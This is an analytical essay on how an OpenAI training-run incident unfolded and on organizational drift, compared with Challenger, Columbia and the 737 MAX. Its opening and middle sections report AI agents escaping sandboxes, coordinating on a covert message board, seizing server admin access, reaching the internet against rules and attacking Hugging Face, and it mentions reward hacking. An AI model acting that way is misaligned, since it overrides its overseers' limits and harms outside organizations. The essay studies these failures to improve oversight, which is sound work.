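On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied them with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to get onto the internet, which OpenAI had forbidden. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents with internet access.

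This team therefore knew that the isolation had failed in two ways. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next. The team may have reported the problem to someone who did nothing, or decided that it was too small to report. Only the second would mean that the team itself had accepted the failure.

Waiting to act could make the problem worse, because a model in training can learn to repeat misbehaviour that goes uncorrected. At NASA, overlooking one eroded O-ring did not make the next one erode faster. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on. Serious unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, had also risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July were copies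 of a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and the company thinks this kind of experience probably made the idea more obvious to them.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the test run

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

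Of the decisions OpenAI has disclosed, this one comes closest to accepting a known risk. The responders accepted that the test could continue while its agents were outside their limits. They knew which test was responsible, that its agents were communicating, and that the agents were reaching parts of the network they shouldn't have. It isn't clear whether the responders also knew about the administrator access or what the other team had seen in May.

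OpenAI hasn't given the staff's reasons. The alert may have looked harmless because it came from a hacking test. Scanning a network would alarm a security team almost anywhere else, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so staff could have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. If so, they overlooked the difference between attacking the target in the exercise and attacking OpenAI's own server.

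The agents went on using their administrator access until 4 July.

### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents' activity eventually overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorized account and other evidence that someone had taken control as an administrator. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and built a replacement. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

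The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had found the board eight days before the compromise was discovered, and another team had seen it in May. The rebuild happened to wipe the board. OpenAI therefore went ahead with the restart believing it had closed a hole in a server. Nobody in charge seems to have asked why agents in separate tests were cooperating to find holes.

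The response was fast and competent for an ordinary break-in, but it dealt only with the server and did not address the agents' behaviour. Similarly, NASA had repaired the tiles in 1983 without recording any fix for the foam. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the replacement server came online.

### Who noticed the attack

Agents that were stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour separately, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed no customer content except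 five datasets that appeared to be linked to the test.

OpenAI didn't notice this as it happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent system, but didn't know whose it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on the server led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. On 21 July, OpenAI made its role public and put its review under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026).

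The inquiry on 17 July shows that little of what OpenAI's staff had learned was available to the people who needed it. By that date, different groups at the company had seen agents reach the internet, organize themselves on a message board, move through a network and take over a server. Someone who knew all four would have had good reason to check the company's own agents when Hugging Face described its attacker. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack began.

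### Two employees' emails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The report was based partly on messages the newspaper had seen. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

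Workers also asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees told the newspaper that the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development.

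The emails are better evidence than most of the statements by people who resigned from OpenAI, because reporters saw them, they were written before the attack, and they describe the kind of gap that OpenAI later named as one of the attack's causes. But the newspaper didn't publish them in full, so it isn't clear whether the two employees meant the monitors missing from ExploitGym or something else.

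The release schedule doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released to customers, played a smaller part. A company that rushes its tests to release one model may well build a test system too weak for all its models, but nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

The executives who replied had received the warning, whereas the leaders who approved the July restart lacked information that others had. The executives may have thought the danger was small, but they weighed it against a release date and gave the date priority.

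### The case that this was simply bad security

Several outside experts see no need for a theory about organizations. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and prioritized beating its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed very bad security and sloppy training, though he thought other companies were not much better.

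OpenAI's treatment of outside researchers partly supports them. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs. The report made little progress until one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey directly, as well as friends at OpenAI. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

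Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and others later took theirs to senior leaders and the board, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Most of these complaints were about theft. In 2023, for example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo on how easily China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with board members after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4. Protecting against spies is a different problem from containing AI agents, although a company that neglects one may neglect the other.

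According to Reuters, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says that it now reviews the tools regularly, and that it had tested the sandbox that the agents later defeated using previously unknown flaws. Both accounts can be true, because a few months of small changes may make a sandbox different from the one that was tested.

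This is the kind of drift Rasmussen described. It would be normalization of deviance if OpenAI had required a security review of each change and staff had grown used to skipping it. The three people didn't mention such a rule, and if there wasn't one, "neglect" is a better word.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, calling the attack the foreseeable result of an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*. OpenAI replied that since the attack it had worked thoroughly and transparently to understand the problem, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

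### Escapes at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's competitors had similar accidents, which makes it harder to blame the attack on one badly run company. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic had found its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Frenkel and colleagues note that Google and Meta have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. They add that OpenAI has had the most known incidents, including some that experts consider the most troubling.

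All four companies seem to have relied on test environments built for weaker models. But the companies didn't know about these attacks when they happened, and an organization can't normalize an escape that nobody has noticed. In judging whether deviance was normalized, what staff saw before the attacks matters more than the number of attacks, and OpenAI's staff had seen a good deal.

### Had escapes become normal?

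The first of the four questions for any case is whether there was a stated standard. There was one for the agents, because OpenAI had forbidden them to use the internet or contact one another in many of these environments. The standard for the staff is less clear. OpenAI had an incident response plan, but it set out to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart only after the attack, so the on-call staff may not have broken any rule on 27 June.

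Some staff knew about each departure, so the answer to the second question is yes. There is little evidence on the third question, whether they accepted it through normal procedure. The advice of 27 June came from the people whose job was to give it, but OpenAI has disclosed no waiver, written justification or sign-off by a manager. NASA, by contrast, recorded its acceptance of O-ring erosion in a series of signed documents.

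The answer to the fourth question, about the baseline, is evidence against normalization. The leaders who dealt with the compromise on 5 July couldn't have judged it against earlier escapes they had never heard of. An organization can't use what it accepted last time as its new standard unless it remembers accepting it. NASA's reviewers had earlier acceptances to cite, but each group at OpenAI appears to have made its judgment without knowing about earlier ones. This is structural secrecy, which in this case made normalization less likely but also reduced safety.

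The case for normalization is stronger among lower-level staff, who watched agents cheat all the time. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing it as intended, as a common problem that it constantly works to fix. Most cases are minor, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Staff who see this every week could easily regard a message board as another shortcut, and then regard movement through the network the same way. NASA's label "in-family" similarly made foam strikes seem familiar. OpenAI has acknowledged that novel behaviour by agents doesn't always fit its categories of safety or security incident, which would make such a mistake more likely. But it has published nothing that shows what the responders compared the June alert with, so this explanation is a guess.

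The time span is also short. Vaughan studied decisions made over nine years, whereas only six weeks separated the first sighting in May from the restart in July. Habits can form quickly in a company that runs tests around the clock, but three decisions, apparently made by different groups, are weak evidence of a habit.

On the present evidence, failed escalation explains what happened from late May to 7 July better than normalization does. Several people had parts of the information, but it didn't reach those who decided on the restart. Weak security explains why the agents could get out. The executives' reply to the two emails looks like an ordinary decision to put a deadline first, which neither failed escalation nor weak security explains.

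### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The blog post also lists weaknesses in OpenAI's response to early warnings among the causes of the incident, but the introduction to the technical report doesn't.

After almost any accident, investigators can find some signal that could have led somebody to act, so a company that says it "could" have acted concedes very little. "Should" implies that the signals were good enough to act on at the time. The events of 27 June support "should", because the responders didn't need hindsight to know that agents were moving through the network. For the sighting in May, the choice of word depends on what the team saw and whom it told, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The company says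 it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

### The new rules and the run of 20 September

In June, the on-call staff presumed that a run should continue unless they could prove it was dangerous. OpenAI's new procedure reverses that presumption. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

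An early test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that no automatic system stopped the run and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. It isn't clear whether the alert counted as one of the most severe, or when anyone saw it. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had improved its detection more than its ability to respond. The company's later decision to pause other work with its most capable models was much more cautious than its response to the compromise in July.

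The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Most of the 80 may have been minor, and not all were necessarily successful attacks. The alleged incidents involve the Wikimedia Foundation, a widely used library of software packages and Australian government websites, among others.

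Late disclosure matters because affected organizations can't look for damage until they know that something happened. By the start of October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Eighty cases would also allow a better test for normalization than the three decisions before the Hugging Face attack, because an investigator could check whether staff let agents go further each time before stepping in.

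## Records that would show the drift

The leaders who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 didn't know about the message board that other staff had already found. NASA's managers, by contrast, had years of signed documents about the O-rings and used them to justify flying. To notice gradual change, a company needs records that carry over from one decision to the next, and people who compare each new entry with the original standard as well as the previous one.

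### Keeping the original requirement in view

A fixed baseline can be as simple as an extra column on the form that reviewers sign before each release. For every requirement, the form lists the original standard with its date and reason, the current standard, what the last release got and what the team now proposes. In the earlier example, where testing fell from 100 days to 27 over eight releases, reviewers of the eighth release would have seen both numbers on one line. They could still have approved the plan, but they would have known that it cut testing by 73% from the original standard as well as by 15% from the previous release.

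If nobody remembers why the old standard was 100 days, reviewers may assume it reflects slow, outdated tools and learn to skip that column, so the record should include the reason as well as the number. If the 100 days allowed for three rounds of fine-tuning, and the team can now do three rounds in 40 days, it has met the purpose of the rule and can say so. The company should then add the new standard without deleting the old one, or the baseline will start moving again.

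A comparison also fails when the measure stops detecting change. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", than it had been in earlier assessments. The company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Reviewers who compared two models on tests like these could see identical scores and miss a real difference.

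### A chart that adds up small shortfalls

Reviewers may excuse each small shortfall even with the original figure in front of them. Manufacturers have a similar problem when a machine slips out of adjustment so slowly that every part looks nearly right. One remedy is the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of the shortfalls.

To apply it to testing time, a company chooses a target T, an allowance k for ordinary variation, and a level at which the alarm goes off. If release number i gets xᵢ days of testing, the new total is

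Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + (T − k) − xᵢ)

Suppose the target is 30 days of testing, the allowance is 2 days, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10. A release then adds to the total only if it gets fewer than 28 days. Longer tests lower the total, but never below zero, so a company can't use generous testing years ago to offset cuts today.

| Release | Days of testing | Cut from previous level | Total with target fixed at 30 | Total if the target follows the last release |
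|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 0 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth release, although no step exceeded two days. If the company resets the target to the number of days the last release got, the total stays at zero and the alarm never goes off. With the fixed target, the chart also detects a standard that has slipped and then held steady. For example, a run of 26-day tests would set off the alarm at the sixth release.

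*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper on accident warnings, offers a framework for setting alarm thresholds. An alarm above 5 would have gone off one release earlier in this example, but it would also produce more false alarms, and people who keep getting false alarms stop looking into them. If testing times varied randomly around 30 days with a standard deviation of four, the alarm above 5 would go off by chance about once in 15 releases, compared with about once in 70 for the alarm above 10.

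Days are also a crude measure, because a team can record 30 days of testing but spend 10 of them waiting for a working version of the model. A company would learn more from separate charts for hours of expert red teaming, or for the share of automated judgments that people reread. A manager can also turn off the warning by lowering the target, so changing the target should require the same approval as breaking the rule.

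### Waivers that run out

A waiver register lists every requirement the company has decided not to meet for now. Each entry gives the requirement in its original words, the size of the departure, the reason for it, the person responsible for ending it and an expiry date. On that date the original requirement applies again unless somebody makes a new case for an extension. The register also keeps a running count of open waivers and of each waiver's renewals.

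The number of open waivers matters because people usually approve them one at a time. Suppose 12 waivers are open on the same model and each has a 2% chance of hiding a serious problem. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one serious problem is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Each approval may have been reasonable, but a manager asked to accept a 22% risk would probably refuse.

Renewals of a waiver would also show the drift. Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the shuttle boosters six times. In a log that tracked renewals, those waivers would have appeared as one entry that he had renewed repeatedly with no repair.

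Some waivers are better limited by a condition than by an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Waivers could work the same way. If OpenAI had allowed its hacking tests to run without monitors only while the sandbox kept agents off the internet, that permission would have ended in late May, when staff saw agents online. But those staff would have had to know about the condition, so staff as well as managers need to be able to read the register.

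People under pressure can make a register look better without fixing anything. Marshall's staff closed the O-ring problem in the tracking system while the seals still had no fix. NASA labelled a foam strike an "action", which meant it didn't have to find the cause before the next launch. A falling count may therefore mean that staff have fixed problems or only relabelled them. To tell the difference, the company also has to record every closure and reclassification, with a reason.

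### Near misses that somebody has to answer

An entry in a near-miss log describes what happened, what prevented the harm, and whether that was a working safeguard or luck. Staff should record the luck explicitly because people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success.

Writing an event down doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memos that Leon Ray drafted about the booster joints. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them upward by a route that avoids the managers under pressure to release. A company could give a named person a week to answer each entry with a repair, a waiver or a decision to stop. If the week passed with no answer, or only "noted", the entry would go to the next level up.

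OpenAI's experience shows what such a duty might achieve. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, followed up on a letter it had sent Anthropic on 10 August 2026 by citing OpenAI's acknowledgement that a team had seen the agents' unauthorized communication in late May but that nobody had escalated its significance. The office also asked for Anthropic's rules on when an incident must go to the leadership. If the team had logged the May sighting under a one-week deadline, someone would have had to answer the entry by early June, more than three weeks before the on-call staff let the test continue.

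Records can show the drift only if the team logs incidents. Agents take forbidden shortcuts so often that logging every case could fill the message board with thousands of trivial entries. Sorting the entries by which safeguard failed would help separate cases like looking up an answer on a public website from cases like escaping a sandbox. Fear of blame causes the opposite problem, because people stop reporting. Barkett and colleagues favour anonymous, no-fault reporting like that used in aviation, which should make this less likely.

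### The sixteen flights missing from the chart

A log of things that went wrong is incomplete unless it also records the occasions when nothing went wrong. During the conference call on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, participants discussed a plot of O-ring damage against temperature that included only flights with damage. Cherry's *'Challenger'* reproduces the data and the introduction to a 1989 paper on the subject by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley.

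The plot covered only the seven flights with damaged field joints. The points formed a rough U, with damage on both cold and warm days, so participants concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. In its message recommending launch, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive" for predicting blow-by, but acknowledged that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat. The U shape depended heavily on one warm flight with two damaged rings. Cherry wonders whether people would have read the plot correctly if only one ring had been damaged on that flight.

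The engineers had left out 16 flights without damage because they thought those flights held no information about temperature. (The boosters from one other flight had sunk, so nobody could inspect them.) All 16 had flown with joints at 66°F or warmer. Among the full 23 flights, all four with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

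(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. That overstates the case slightly, because the 65°F dividing line comes from looking at the data first. But anyone on the call who had the temperatures could have made the comparison with a pencil.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley went further by using logistic regression, a method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some condition, to estimate the chance of damage at each temperature. They then put the risk of a catastrophic field joint failure at 31°F, the launch temperature, at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have lowered the risk to about 2%, also a minimum estimate.

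No earlier shuttle had launched with joints below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F extends the curve 22 degrees beyond the data. The statisticians also knew how the flight had ended when they chose what to analyse. Even the lower estimate, a 2% risk, would mean losing one shuttle in every 50 flights. Still, the full data would have given the engineers a much better answer when managers asked them to quantify the danger.

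An AI company can make the same mistake with its incident log. Suppose agents escape in 5 of the 50 test runs that use a shared server and in 5 of the 5,000 that don't. A log of escapes alone would show five with the server and five without, which would suggest that the server makes no difference. Including the uneventful runs shows that the escape rate is 10% with the server and 0.1% without it.

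### Deciding beforehand what would stop a release

Before testing starts, a safety team can write down which results would stop the release, which would only delay it, and what it expects to find. Once a launch date is close, people can nearly always think of a reason to discount a bad score. A dated prediction makes it easier to recognize that reason as an afterthought.

Recording how confident the team is also helps. Suppose testers are 90% confident, for each of ten models, that it will stay below some limit, and four of the models exceed it. If the testers' confidence was justified and the results were independent, four or more models would exceed the limit only about 1.3% of the time. The company would have good reason to think its testers were overconfident, even if every test had run for its full length and no waiver was open.

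Thiokol had a written prediction of the most rubber an O-ring could lose. When a nozzle O-ring lost nearly twice that amount, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, but he could also waive it, so it stopped no flights. A stopping rule therefore needs to specify who can lift it, and that person shouldn't be responsible for the schedule.

Harsh rules can distort judgment too, as Holden Karnofsky found with Anthropic's old pledge to pause. If every bad result means an indefinite halt, testers may set limits so loose that no model will reach them. A smaller consequence, such as two more weeks of testing, is easier to apply honestly. A list of stopping conditions also can't include dangers that nobody has thought of.

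Companies can also record the conditions for resuming a stopped release. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. If the conditions for ending the pause were written down and dated, anyone could check later whether the measures had caught up or the company had simply waited.

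### What Anthropic keeps and publishes

The archive of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a fixed baseline in the company's public records. When Anthropic completes or significantly changes a goal, it moves the old version to the archive with its original wording, target date and outcome. The archived goal about finding jailbreaks also includes the company's prediction from February 2026, which expressed "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic also promises to try to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't achieve it.

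The Roadmap is limited because Anthropic grades itself, publishes only a redacted version, and doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, as GovAI points out. Some goals also measure activity more than safety. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic counted one goal as achieved because it had launched a set of ambitious research projects, though it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

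Anthropic's Risk Reports serve partly as a waiver register. Under its policy, the company must either keep to the safeguards it describes in a report or track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. Readers should learn of such a deviation within about six months. But the company decides which deviations are noteworthy, and the policy doesn't require each one to have an owner or an expiry date.

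The reports also use a moving baseline, because the policy requires a comparison with the previous Risk Report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes "since the most recent Risk Report", and the February edition compares its safeguards with those in the previous report. As with the policy's changelog, readers have to add up the changes themselves, which Anthropic could fix with one extra column.

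However, the August report corrects an earlier conclusion, which NASA's flight reviews rarely did. Anthropic had found that filters against biological weapons were off in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. It still raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", and acknowledged that other such gaps were now more likely.

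The correction is informative only because the original rating was written down. But the February report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so comparing successive lists of safeguards wouldn't have revealed the gap. A careful record can also preserve a weak argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

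Anthropic staff can also report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name, to the officer in charge of the policy or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. The company must investigate, document what it finds, and update its board every quarter on all reports, including unfounded ones. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

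These records should help the board see whether breaches are becoming more common. They are less useful against normalization, because a practice that has become normal often breaks no written rule. If testers reread fewer automated judgments each month and the policy sets no minimum, a worried colleague has no breach to report but could record the concern in a near-miss log.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

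In September 2026, OpenAI proposed continuing frontier training only with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to "a given context", which for a training run would include the sandbox, the network and the monitoring.

A safety case can expose drift if its assumptions are precise enough for someone to notice when they fail. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests would probably have included the claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet. The team that saw agents online in May would have had evidence against that claim, and the company would have needed a new argument before continuing. Requiring a safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

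A team that writes a new safety case for every model can adjust its argument to whatever the latest model does. One year it argues that the model cannot escape, and the next that it could escape but is unlikely to try. Both arguments may be sound, but the second leaves less margin, and a reader who sees only the newest case won't know that anything has changed. Each case should therefore list the claims that have become weaker since the first one. For AI systems that carry information from one interaction to the next, Kasneci and Kasneci make the related recommendation that safety cases report measurements over time, under realistic working conditions.

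It also matters which models a company keeps records for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around human oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that kept these records only for its products would have had none for that model.

### NASA had the paperwork

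NASA kept most of these records in some form and still drifted. It had a signed waiver for the booster joint, a problem-tracking system, a launch constraint and a formal review before every flight. The paperwork may even have made the drift easier, since each signed acceptance became a precedent for the next. Barkett and colleagues warn that people normalize deviance by following rules, so adding rules and compliance requirements is unlikely to be enough.

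The change was hard to see partly because NASA's records lacked the comparisons that would have made it obvious. Reviewers compared new damage with old damage, and the temperature plot left out most of the flights. Some staff also distrusted the statistical methods that would have brought the evidence together. "Statistics don't count for anything," Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

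After the Challenger accident, a National Research Council committee audited NASA's hazard reviews (*Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management*, 1988). The committee thought NASA's new method for ranking the possible failures on its list of critical items was a significant step forward, but wanted it simpler. Without a ranking, it is hard to see which risks on a long list of accepted risks most need attention.

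The rest of the objection stands. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full history of the erosion in a single briefing, but the shuttle kept flying. People who already consider a risk acceptable can renew the waiver and explain away the alarm, usually in good faith. An overworked team may also fill in the new forms by copying the answers from the last release.

Records are more likely to change a decision if a warning changes the default. For example, when the cumulative sum passes its limit or a waiver expires, the release could wait until someone with no stake in the schedule has responded to the warning in writing.

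## Outside checks and staff who report concerns

Good records can still fail if the people reading them also approved the earlier departures. Someone who took no part in those decisions has less to defend and is more likely to ask why the rule existed.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, partly because people under ordinary oversight can't cause it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two counterexamples that outside reviewers found. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. People with the right access caused both incidents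 by mistake, without any stealth.

The reviewers couldn't tell which of Google's teams would use the model or who would supervise it, so they had to guess how much the flaw mattered. Outside reviewers need access to the people and documents behind a decision. They also need the original standard, because without it they will compare the latest plan with the previous one, as insiders do. They must not be responsible for the schedule.

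### NASA's independent technical authority

After the *Columbia* accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers, with the sole power to waive technical requirements and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the shuttle program's managers could not have decided alone to classify the foam strike of October 2002 as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

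NASA created the authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. A year later, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed the next launch because foam could still come off from part of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Neither appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely.

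This process was better than the one before *Challenger* because the person who made the final decision had heard the objection and explained why he disagreed. But he was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired. NASA later moved much of the authority into the engineering departments of its field centres, an arrangement quite different from the separate body the board had described.

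The shuttle flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without another disaster. By the earlier calculation, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight, so we can't tell from it whether the authority made flights safer.

An AI company could give one official the sole power to waive a test or to decide that a threshold doesn't apply. That would make it harder to cut testing time or reinterpret thresholds under pressure. But it would have done little about the warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026, which never reached the senior people who needed them.

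### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems confidentially. NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

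The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to send out alerts about hazards. But the reports are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. If reports of a problem double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or they may trust the system more. Flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades, so it is hard to say how many accidents the reports prevented.

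A similar system for AI companies would help most when teams ignore warnings. If the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in late May had filed a report, Anthropic, Google and Meta could have checked their own test environments. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a dozen people may work on a particular test, while thousands of pilots may fly the same approach. The details that make a report useful could therefore identify its author.

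Barkett and colleagues also want an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. Such a body could establish what staff knew before an accident, but it would usually begin its work too late to stop gradual drift.

### How oversight of Boeing weakened

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Barkett and colleagues use them as their main example of an outside check weakening along with the company it was supposed to control.

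When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and let Boeing certify the plane as a variant of the old one, which saved airlines expensive simulator training. The new plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

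Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety analysis. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust their work when it should have verified it independently. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certification.

The FAA had a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. Some of what went wrong was also deception rather than normalization: in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator that never loosens its standards can still approve a dangerous design if the company lies about it.

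Barkett and colleagues think AI companies certify themselves in much the same way, because they write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Oversight of AI companies is weaker than oversight of Boeing was in one respect, because the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, while AI companies don't need a US regulator's approval to release a new model.

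### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular outside audits of the leading AI companies. Auditors would examine whole organizations as well as individual models, including models used only internally. They would see governance records, training processes and how each company divides its computing power, and they would interview staff.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want leading companies to soon reach the second, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, so for now even a good audit might miss a lie like the one about MCAS.

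Governance records are the most useful for detecting normalization, because auditors could use them to see whether reviewers defended a short test by citing an earlier one. With enough access, auditors could in principle catch all the relevant kinds of drift, which are changes in testing time, thresholds, safety documents and the handling of warnings. Auditors who lack that access would mostly be checking whether the company's documents agree with one another.

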